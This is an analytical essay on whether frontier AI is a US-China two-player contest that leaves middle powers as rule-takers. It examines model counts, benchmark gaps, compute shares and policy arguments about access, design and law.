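# Is frontier AI a two-player contest that leaves other states as rule-takers?

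## What does the argument claim, and who makes it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations build them, and the best known are American (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI) or Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek). Many analysts infer from this, and from the money and machinery behind the companies, that the United States and China will control advanced AI and that every other state will have to accept the terms they set. The idea dates from about 2017, and governments now plan with it in mind. Dozens of them have published strategies for "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, according to *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House.

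Building a frontier model takes people, compute, chips and capital. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), cites estimates that fewer than 1,000 researchers worldwide can do the work. Compute is the processing capacity of specialised chips. Developers use it to train a model, by fitting its billions of internal parameters to data, and then to run the model for users. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. The chips come from a long supply chain with several chokepoints, steps that depend on a few suppliers whom buyers cannot quickly replace. Much of the capital comes from the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle).

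Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. It runs from near 0, when there are many small suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one. Two equal suppliers score 5,000, and a higher score means one supplier holds more than half.

A middle power, in this debate, is an advanced or large economy outside the United States and China that has real state capacity but no frontier AI developer. France, India and the United Kingdom are common examples, but the group has no exact boundary. In AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht used the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand. That excludes Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and includes the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, only through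 the European Union's membership. Counting middle powers this way therefore tends to underrate their leverage. A rule-taker is a state that must accept terms it had no real part in setting.

### The five premises

Writers seldom set the argument out step by step. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The frontier developers are in two countries, the United States and China.
2. So is the great bulk of the compute.
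3. So is the design of AI chips.
4. The capital that frontier development needs is private, sits in those two countries, and exceeds what other states can budget.
5. A state that lacks developers, compute, chip design and capital must accept terms set by those that have them.

The conclusion is that every other state is a rule-taker.

Premises 1 to 4 describe where things are, which anyone with good data can check. All four could be true without making any state a rule-taker. Concentrated supply is a reason to look for dependence, but it doesn't determine who sets the rules. Airbus and Boeing build nearly all the world's large passenger jets, yet airlines use the competition between them to bargain, and governments whose countries build no jets still decide which aircraft may fly over their territory.

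The conclusion therefore needs premise 5. Leicht's essay for AI Frontiers nearly states it outright, arguing that middle powers do not control compute, model weights (the trained parameters) or the advanced systems themselves, so their access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) supports the same premise with theory. It argues that inequality in AI has shifted from who can use the technology to who can produce it, and borrows two ideas from international political economy to explain why that matters. Structural power, Susan Strange's term, is the capacity to shape the framework within which others have to act. Weaponised interdependence, from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, occurs when a state uses its control of a network hub to watch others or shut them out.

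Premise 5 combines several claims, any of which could be false. The best systems must be considerably more useful than cheap or open alternatives, a gap called the frontier premium. The states and companies that have the technology must be able to withhold it and willing to lose the sales. Everyone else must have nothing that those states and companies need in return. The argument also contains a tension that its advocates tend to overlook. A buyer with two rival sellers is in a better position than a buyer with one, so the more evenly matched the United States and China are, the easier it should be for a third country to play them off against each other. The claim that there are two players therefore supports the claim that other states are rule-takers only if both sellers make similar demands, or if each insists that its customers buy from nobody else.

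### Three senses of rule-taking

A state can be a "rule-taker" on terms of access, on the design of the technology, or on law. Evidence about one does not settle the others, but writers on the subject often conflate them.

Terms of access cover who may use a model or buy a chip, at what price, on what conditions, and whether the supplier can stop supplying it. Governments influence these terms mainly through export controls, which legally require official permission before a good, technology or service goes to foreigners. In June 2026, one such order led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Conditions can also be diplomatic. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains, which has 24 signatories. According to the draft, which Reuters reported in August, a signatory cannot also belong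 to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Such a rule would stop a third country from using one seller's offer to bargain with the other. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, so for now it is better evidence of what some officials want than of what any state has had to accept.

The design of AI systems also constrains the states that use them, though less visibly. A model's developers make choices before it reaches users, such as which languages it handles well and what it refuses to do, and the systems around it follow technical standards that somebody has set. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that countries building on Chinese cloud services, models, identity systems and payment platforms also take on Chinese standards, and that Beijing gains lasting political leverage. The Chatham House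 paper applies the point to both superpowers, warning that a state aligned with either one may have to adopt its patron's standards, regulations and values even where these conflict with preferences at home.

Law concerns who writes the binding rules, national or international. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, cites a warning from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, that 118 countries have no representation in the major discussions on AI governance. This figure concerns international rule-making and doesn't show whether any of those countries can pass its own AI law and enforce it against foreign companies. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, treats design and law together, complaining that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is "built, tested, and governed".

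A state can be a rule-taker in one sense and not in another. The European Union depends heavily on American models and cloud services, but Brookings acknowledges that access to its market has changed how large American technology companies behave. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to bargain for privileged access to American models and data centres. The Chatham House paper calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but it still depends on American-designed technology.

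### From data to compute

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, set out the full thesis in June 2017, well before anyone worried about access to large language models. His *New York Times* essay, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that success in AI reinforces itself. More data makes a better product, a better product collects more data, and more data attracts talent that improves the product again. Lee thought that only the United States and China had the talent, market share and data to start this cycle. Other states would lose jobs to automation without being able to tax the companies that profited from it. To support their unemployed, they would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied their software and become its "economic dependent", accepting welfare subsidies in return for leaving their markets open to its companies.

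Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, popularized the two-country picture. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about the book, Lee said that AI had moved from discovery to implementation. Lee argued that because the algorithms were widely known, speed, execution, capital and data would decide the outcome, and that China had an edge in each. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, a public conversation in New York, Lee estimated that Chinese companies had perhaps three to four times as many users and three to four times as much information on each, or about ten times the data. Lee said that whether the two countries competed or collaborated, they would "co-lead" and be far ahead of everyone else. Lee added that this forecast assumed no new breakthrough on the scale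 of deep learning, and that the United States would probably lead such a breakthrough if one came, as it arguably did with large language models.

Others adopted the idea within months. In June 2018 the technology investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, quoted Lee at length, observed that only the United States and China had top-tier AI companies, and called the resulting dependence "tantamount to a new kind of colonialism". The Next Web (2018) summed up Hogarth's concern as a duopoly that would make other countries choose a sponsor or band together, which are still roughly their options today. The political scientist Steve Weber (2018), in *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?*, suggested that the two machine-learning superpowers' relations with everybody else might matter more than the race between them.

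The two-country thesis had critics from the start. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), Michael Horowitz argued that the competition would not be limited to the United States and China, because "AI is software—not hardware" and a general-purpose technology would draw in many countries. The assumption about hardware now looks wrong, because frontier models need chips and data centres on a scale that few expected in 2018. This is the main reason the two-country thesis looks stronger than it did then.

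Although the conclusion is much the same, the argument for it has changed. For Lee, the scarce input was data, which accumulates wherever there are users. Now it is compute, which consists of data centres under a government's jurisdiction and physical goods that pass through customs. In Lee's version the supplier is desperate to stay in the dependent country's market, whereas the current fear is that it may refuse to serve that market at all. The companies have also changed. Lee named seven that were making extensive use of AI and taking over markets abroad: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Lee was right about the countries, but less so about the companies and the reasons. This could mean that the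 conclusion is robust, or that people reach it first and find the reasons afterwards.

### "The AI Divide"

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* on 10 February 2026, is the strongest recent statement of the argument. Winter-Levy and Leicht open by asserting that the United States and China will control the future of AI. By their figures, 70 percent of leading machine-learning researchers work in the two countries, which also hold 90 percent of the world's computing power (apparently 75 percent in the United States plus 15 percent in China) and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other states combined. In earlier technological revolutions, countries behind the frontier could adopt new tools gradually and catch up. This time, they argue, the middle powers face a trap: their access to AI depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing,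 they are exposed to job losses, cybercrime and military surprise whether or not they share in the benefits, and they lack the leverage to shape what the developers do.

The argument about access is that a country cannot stockpile AI capabilities against an embargo as it can weapons, manufactured goods or fuel. Each query to a frontier system runs in real time on infrastructure that a handful of American companies own and that the US government can restrict. Building data centres at home helps only in part, because the models on them need continual updates from the provider, and the chips need maintenance and replacement through supply chains that the United States controls. Winter-Levy and Leicht concede that a cut-off today would do limited damage, since few hospitals, power grids or armed forces yet depend on frontier AI. They worry about what will happen as that changes, because both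 powers have used other dependencies as leverage. China has restricted exports of rare earths, and in December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food safety standards.

The claim about stockpiling holds for models that a company serves from its own machines. It holds much less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. Once a government has downloaded such a model, no foreign government can switch it off, although the model will age and running it still takes chips. How much protection this gives depends on the frontier premium. Winter-Levy and Leicht likewise write that the success of any strategy will rest "above all" on how much frontier capabilities matter compared with the second-best alternatives.

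Their explanation of why the gap should last is a loop in which compute lets a company train better models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more compute. It resembles Lee's circle, with compute in place of data. The loop is persuasive as an account of why leaders stay ahead, and it partly explains why premises 1, 2 and 4 tend to be true together, but it is weaker as a forecast. It depends on revenue staying with whoever trains the models, and the authors accept that value may end up elsewhere in the supply chain. It also depends on imitation being slow or expensive, and they leave open whether followers can keep trailing the frontier by a year or so at much lower cost. Even if the loop never broke, it would show only that others stay behind, not that they have to obey the leaders.

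By the third paragraph the article has already softened, with the statement that "enduring marginalization is not inevitable." Winter-Levy and Leicht then describe three ways for a middle power to keep its access:

- Bandwagoning means tying the country closely to one superpower, as Britain appears to be doing with the United States. It is the simplest route, and it leaves the country most exposed if its patron's goodwill fades.
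- Hedging means courting both, as Malaysia does. It works while markets stay open and systems remain interoperable, and could fail if the world divides into blocs.
- Sovereignty means spending enough on compute and talent to have a real chance of reaching the frontier. France professes this aim. An underfunded attempt could strand a country in an unprofitable second tier.

Access alone would leave these countries as customers, so the authors also want them to find an economic niche that the great powers cannot copy or bypass. Their model for this is ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that every advanced chip factory needs. ASML provides leverage because chipmakers never stop needing its machines and expertise. Training data provides less, since a country that sells it once, or lets others scrape it, has nothing left to bargain with. The authors also see openings in robotics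 and advanced manufacturing, where Japan, South Korea and Germany are strong and American capacity is limited.

All of this counts against premise 5 in its unqualified form. If a Dutch company can hold a position that Washington cannot soon replace, then at least one state without a frontier developer has something to trade. Winter-Levy and Leicht defend something closer to a warning that most middle powers will become rule-takers on their present course, because their leverage rests on assets "they have not yet secured and could easily squander." That claim is easier to defend than the opening sentence, and it leaves open the possibility that these states could avoid becoming rule-takers by changing course.

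### Who accepts the framing, and who resists it

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as "fundamentally a two-country race" and focuses mostly on how the two countries differ. The United States is betting on the most advanced models and hardware, while China puts more weight on rapid adoption at home, low-cost open models, and exporting whole technology systems. Other countries appear mainly as markets for Chinese models and systems. The bank expects that supplying much of the developing world will bring geopolitical leverage and influence over standards, which is premise 5 in outline, but it does not ask what those countries could do about it.

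Segal comes nearer to the full argument, calling the AI world "currently bipolar", with forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024, and quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Military research is a small part of what any state spends, so this is a much weaker claim than premise 4. Segal writes that middle powers "will never be able to catch up", but only in a scenario where frontier development still needs colossal energy, compute and capital, and AI systems become able to improve themselves rapidly. Segal's more original point is that companies could set technical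 and safety standards before governments do, and could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over tax or content moderation. If so, some of the rules that other states have to take would come from companies rather than from Washington or Beijing. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the same institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, has a different emphasis and presents other countries as key players in their own right.

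Critics of the two-player framing mostly accept that frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China. Späth agrees that no other state can secure every layer of the technology for itself, however much it spends, but argues that only those two countries are in a race where coming first matters. On this view, other states need AI that is good enough for their purposes, and they can get it by adapting open models, which have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within months. Späth therefore thinks governments that strain to build their own frontier model are pursuing the wrong goal. Their choice is between forms of "managed dependency", in which they decide which layers to secure, which to concede, and to whom. The argument depends on open models continuing to catch up, which Späth says they do partly because cheaper models are trained on the outputs of the leading ones,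 a practice the leading companies are trying to stop.

The Chatham House paper objects instead that even the superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient because the supply chains are too entangled. It recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share the effort with other states, or hedge across suppliers, though it expects none of these to deliver independence. A February report on AI sovereignty from Brookings (2026) likewise argues that no country can entirely separate itself from the global foundations of AI. The September Brookings paper is more pessimistic and expects middle powers to fall irretrievably behind unless they act together, but it distinguishes dependence from "subordination" and argues that subordination is avoidable. American companies rely on lithography, optics, wafers and memory chips from Europe, Japan and South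 Korea, much as those places rely on American processors and models. The paper is cautious about using this mutual dependence as a threat and would prefer that it gave all sides a reason for restraint, but governments may not show that restraint in a serious dispute.

Katja Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment ...*, also for Chatham House, goes further and doubts that the concentration itself will last. Bego argues that distrust between states, rising defence budgets and the drive for sovereign technology may start to produce a market with more than two poles. This is a forecast, so premises 1 to 4 could be accurate now and stop being accurate later if Bego is right.

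Three days after "The AI Divide" appeared, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in a contest other than the one at the frontier, adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that succeeds at this still needs somebody to supply the models, so the plan does not reduce the worry about access.

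## Are the strongest models built only in the United States and China?

Premise 1 is that the frontier developers are in two countries. Published counts of AI models by country are hard to use as a check because they differ on which country leads and how many others are competing.

### How the counting rule decides the number of players

Most figures in circulation come from the research group Epoch AI's database of "notable" models. Its staff choose the entries by hand for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a snapshot from 12 February and listed 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model counts towards every country where an author's institution is based, so joint projects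 can appear more than once.

South Korea's science ministry then asked Stanford to check the Korean entries again. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026), Stanford agreed to raise the Korean figure to eight. Brookings reports that the ministry now cites 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight Korean models for 2025. All three totals rose within months because Epoch keeps adding older models to the database. Four of the eight Korean models come from LG AI Research, which has as many entries for the year as DeepSeek. The count is a fair measure of how much serious work a country does, but a poor measure of how good its best model is.

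The answer also depends on the period counted. The Asia Business Daily also reports a cumulative count to November 2025, in which the United States has 634 of 948 models, China has 133, and South Korea is tenth with 17. At least 181 models, or about a fifth, came from neither the United States nor China. Much of that share comes from years when a university group could still produce a notable model.

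Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also uses Epoch data, but has a larger sample in which China leads. Of 164 models released in 2025, 79 were Chinese, 68 were American and 17 came from other countries. That is nine more American models and 44 more Chinese ones than in the ministry's figures. The Chinese count most likely rises more because Chinese companies release many competent models that a curator looking for landmarks would pass over.

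Another approach is to set a minimum amount of training compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses a threshold of 10²³ operations, which a developer can reach for some hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many countries qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold from a Californian law that is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁶. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fall below it, so neither country hosts a frontier developer by this test.

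Applied strictly, though, the higher threshold excludes more models than its users probably intend. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 × 10²⁴. Even OpenAI's GPT-5 falls below the threshold, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, while xAI's Grok 4 exceeds it, at 5 × 10²⁶. These are rough estimates for 2025 models, and some newer Chinese models are much larger. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (Poleg, 2026) avoids the cut-off by adding up the estimated training compute of all notable models instead of counting them, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

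The field is narrowest when models are ranked by test score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, found that six laboratories had a model above 50 points in mid-July 2026. Four were American (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta) and two were Chinese (Moonshot and Z.ai). By 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places on a new version of the index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

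| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Asia Business Daily | Notable models, all years to November 2025 | 634 | 133 | At least 181 |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models of 2025, first published count | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, four others 1 each |
| Brookings, citing the Korean ministry | Notable models of 2025, later count | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 |
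| Akimitsu | Larger Epoch sample, 2025 | 68 | 79 | 17 |
| Artificial Analysis | Laboratories with a model above 50 points, July 2026 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Huxiu | Ten highest-scoring models, December 2026 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Premise 1 is about the most capable models, so the last two rows are the most relevant to it. Someone can cite the first row just as accurately to show that AI is a broad international field.

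### Concentrated by country, spread out by company

Akimitsu also calculates the HHI by nationality. For 2025, the two large shares contribute 48² + 41² = 3,985 points. Even if one other country had built all 17 remaining models, that would add only a little over 100 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, about 2.5 countries for 2025.

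The paper reports that the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries with equal shares, to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8. The trend since 2023 is credible because the full-year figures for 2025 already show it. The 2026 figure deserves much less weight because it is based on 23 models released up to July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, six and one among three countries would produce that score. If three of the leader's 16 models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would be about 4,750.

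Concentration by company is far lower. The same paper puts the index for developers at around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about twenty companies of equal size. Measured by usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the index is about 1,150. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A business worried about prices therefore has plenty of suppliers to choose from, but that variety is less help to a government worried about export controls, because one order from Washington can bind every American developer at once.

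In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter and American developers 33 percent, leaving about 1 percent for everyone else. OpenRouter is only one platform, and its users are not typical of all AI users, but switching to a French or Korean model there is easy and few people do it.

### How far China is behind

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. This describes the depth of the Chinese industry well, but it doesn't establish whether China's best models are at the frontier. The evidence on that question has changed a good deal during 2026.

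On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that since January the best open-weight models, which were mostly Chinese, had lagged the best closed ones by only four months. The estimates differ partly because CAISI tested one model, and Moonshot released a stronger competitor, Kimi K2.6, the same month.

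The gap then nearly closed. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 beat every American model in a front-end coding test in which people vote for the web page they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) expressed a common reaction. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post by the commentator scaling01 (2026), reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12.

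K3 compared less well with American models on harder tests. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 percent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems on which some American models score close to 90 percent. The British and American government testing institutes examined K3's ability to attack computer systems, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. On 41 recent vulnerabilities in widely used browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

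The American lead over Chinese models has widened again since the summer. On version 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis gave 53 points to both Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 44 to the best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, according to a copy of the announcement in The Code. Version 5 followed on 27 October, and Huxiu reports that the American lead on it grew from 12 points to 18 by 8 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47. In January, the lead was four points on the version then in use.

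Some of that increase comes from the new test. In version 5, questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance carry 60 percent of the weight, up from 45, and long, complicated tasks that a model must carry out by itself account for 55 percent. Chinese models are weak in both areas. On a test of independent research at the launch of version 5, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13. But the change of test cannot explain the move from 12 points to 18, because both figures come from version 5. In about six weeks the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. The American companies had all just released new models, so the gap was probably near a high point in December, much as it was near a low one in July. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated in late November that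 the lag could reach nine months.

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Business Today (2026) quotes the Stanford report as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put the gap at around 3 percent on 9 October. Later that month, the 12-point gap on version 5 was about 21 percent of the leading score. A percentage gap depends heavily on the test's difficulty. When most good models can do most of the tasks, the leader has little room to score higher, so harder tests are better evidence about the frontier.

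China is therefore usually four to nine months behind the frontier, and at the end of 2026 it seems to be falling further behind. On a strict definition of the frontier, premise 1 overstates the number of countries, because the most capable public models have come only from the United States.

### Where is Google DeepMind?

The answer depends partly on how one classifies Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI has not been consistent about this. It credits Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom in the table behind its comparison of the United States and China, although the text above that table attributes every frontier model to the United States. It credits the same laboratory to the United States alone in its table for open and closed models, and names the United Kingdom in a third table, on the pace of progress.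 The classification matters because Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch's scale in November 2025, ahead of the 152.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a month later. If models were assigned to the country where the laboratory has its headquarters, the United Kingdom would have counted as a frontier producer that winter.

Ownership is the better test for the argument about rule-taking. Gemini's weights belong to an American parent company, which decides who may use them and is subject to American law. Britain gets jobs, tax revenue and a large pool of people who know how to build such models, and it can regulate what the laboratory does on British soil. But it cannot order Google to continue or stop serving a third country. The United Kingdom's single entry in the Stanford count is therefore a reasonable measure of what Britain controls, though it understates the skill in London.

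The same goes for talent more generally. Winter-Levy and Leicht estimate that 70 percent of leading researchers work in the two countries. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter citing The Economist, ranks countries by where the first authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, work. China and the United States are far ahead, followed by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Both figures are based on where researchers work, not on their nationality, and many people in American laboratories come from other countries, which could in principle win them back. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, although the country still has more of them than any other.

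Returning researchers would bring valuable knowledge, since so few people have trained a frontier model, but they would not bring chips or weights. The US government also restricts access by nationality. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its June 2026 directive to Anthropic required a licence to release the company's most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States.

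### Is there a third producer?

Outside the United States and China, South Korea has the best claim to building the strongest models. On 26 August Artificial Analysis called it a solid third in AI. According to Kim (2026), in *AAII*, two start-ups had the highest scores from outside the two leading countries, with 47 points for Motif Technologies' Motif 3 and 42 for Upstage's Solar Pro 4. Two conglomerates scored lower, with 35 for SK Telecom's A.X K2 and 31 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, although both models are more than twice the size of Motif 3. Ha Jeong-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, argued that South Korea ranks second, ahead of the United States, if one counts only open-weight models. That ranking, too, depends on which models are counted, because the strongest American models are closed.

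South Korea, in third place, is well behind the United States. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) gives the top American score at the time as 63, 16 points above Motif 3, and explains that the ranking reflects the number of competitive Korean developers more than the strength of any one model. The two Chinese models above 50 in July were Kimi K3, at 57, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 51. In December the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the American leader. That figure comes from a harder version of the index, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but they suggest that South Korea may be closer to China than China is to the United States.

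If Solar Pro 4's score of 42 in the August results was the second highest outside the United States and China, then no model from Mistral, Cohere or the United Arab Emirates that Artificial Analysis had tested by then could have scored higher. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) generously describes the Korean and Emirati models as "top-tier".

Mistral is Europe's best-known developer, but its position has probably weakened. In May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's scale, with a wide margin of error, compared with 146.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 139.3 for DeepSeek-R1, which was released that January. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached about the same level as Mistral's model in October 2024, so Mistral was at least six months behind the frontier. That is close to the average Chinese lag, and calling Mistral a near-frontier developer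 would have been reasonable at the time. Brookings now describes Mistral as a small company that still develops models but is expanding into hosting other companies' models and selling European computing capacity. It says Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

Cohere builds its Command A+ models for businesses that want to run AI on their own systems and keep their data in-house, a market where a company can do well without a frontier model. Its deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha extends that offer to European customers who want an alternative to American suppliers.

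The producers outside the two countries, of which South Korea's are the strongest, are all well below the frontier. A new entrant could still change this, since a year before Kimi K3 few people would have picked Moonshot as the company to come within three points of the lead. South Korea's models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, while the largest frontier models have several trillion. Its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has promised more chips and data next year for an attempt at a top-tier model.

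## Who holds the computing power, and is that two players or one?

Premise 2 is that the great majority of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. The main estimates all support this. They all put the American share above 70 percent, while China's ranges from about 5 to 15 percent depending on what is counted. Because the American share is so much larger, the premise is easier to defend than the description of the contest as "two-player".

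### Three ways to count chips

Nobody keeps a full register of AI chips, so analysts must infer where they are. Most figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, which has tried three methods.

The oldest is a list of clusters, which are large groups of chips wired together to work on one job. Epoch AI records the chips, owner and location of each cluster it can find, mostly from news reports and company announcements. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance on the list was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be strong in supercomputing, had only marginal shares. The list leaves out clusters that nobody has reported, which matters most for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

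Another method is to estimate who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides estimated sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or about five million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling.

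Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, not by location or user. A Google chip in a European data centre counts as Google's, and OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear because they rent almost all of their compute. Epoch AI warns readers about this, but people still quote the figures as if they showed what each country can use.

The newest method uses customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so trade data show where most of them go next, and Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A Taiwanese news report on the study, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also gives China about 18 percent of the chips by number, which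 is higher than its share of compute because many of its chips are weaker models.

| What it counts | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where large clusters stand | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Who owns the chips | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American companies |
| Where chips have gone since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

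The familiar figure of 90 percent for the two countries together, which Winter-Levy and Leicht repeat, seems to come from the cluster list. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same split, with 15 percent for China and 10 for the rest of the world. The customs figures give the two countries 82 percent. That is still a large majority, so premise 2 holds, but it leaves 18 percent for everyone else, which is more than China's share.

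The 90 percent figure was probably always somewhat too high. The cluster list covers only big sites that somebody has written about, while customs records also include servers that go to smaller ones. The difference is not a sign that other countries are catching up, since the American share has been growing lately.

An HHI of 5,000 can mean two equal rivals, or one country with a little over 70 percent and many very small ones. On the customs figures, the American share contributes 72² = 5,184 points, the Chinese share 100, and the remaining 18 percent at most 324, if it were all in one country. The total is between about 5,300 and 5,600, equivalent to 1.8 or 1.9 countries of equal size, even though the American share alone accounts for nearly all of it. The compute figures are much closer to the case of one dominant country than to that of two equal rivals.

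### Who has the other 18 percent?

The rest of the world's compute is scattered, and American companies own some of it. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, owned about another 3 percent, so six American companies owned about 74 percent. The United States itself had received less than 72 percent by then, because its high share in 2026 has since raised the cumulative figure. By this rough calculation, at least a few percent of the world's compute must be American-owned chips in other countries.

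The true figure is probably larger, because the 74 percent leaves out CoreWeave and the smaller American cloud companies, and some of the chips in the United States have foreign owners. But the two datasets use different methods, and their errors could easily be as large as the gap between them. American companies probably own a noticeable part of the 18 percent, perhaps a quarter or more, but this estimate is rough.

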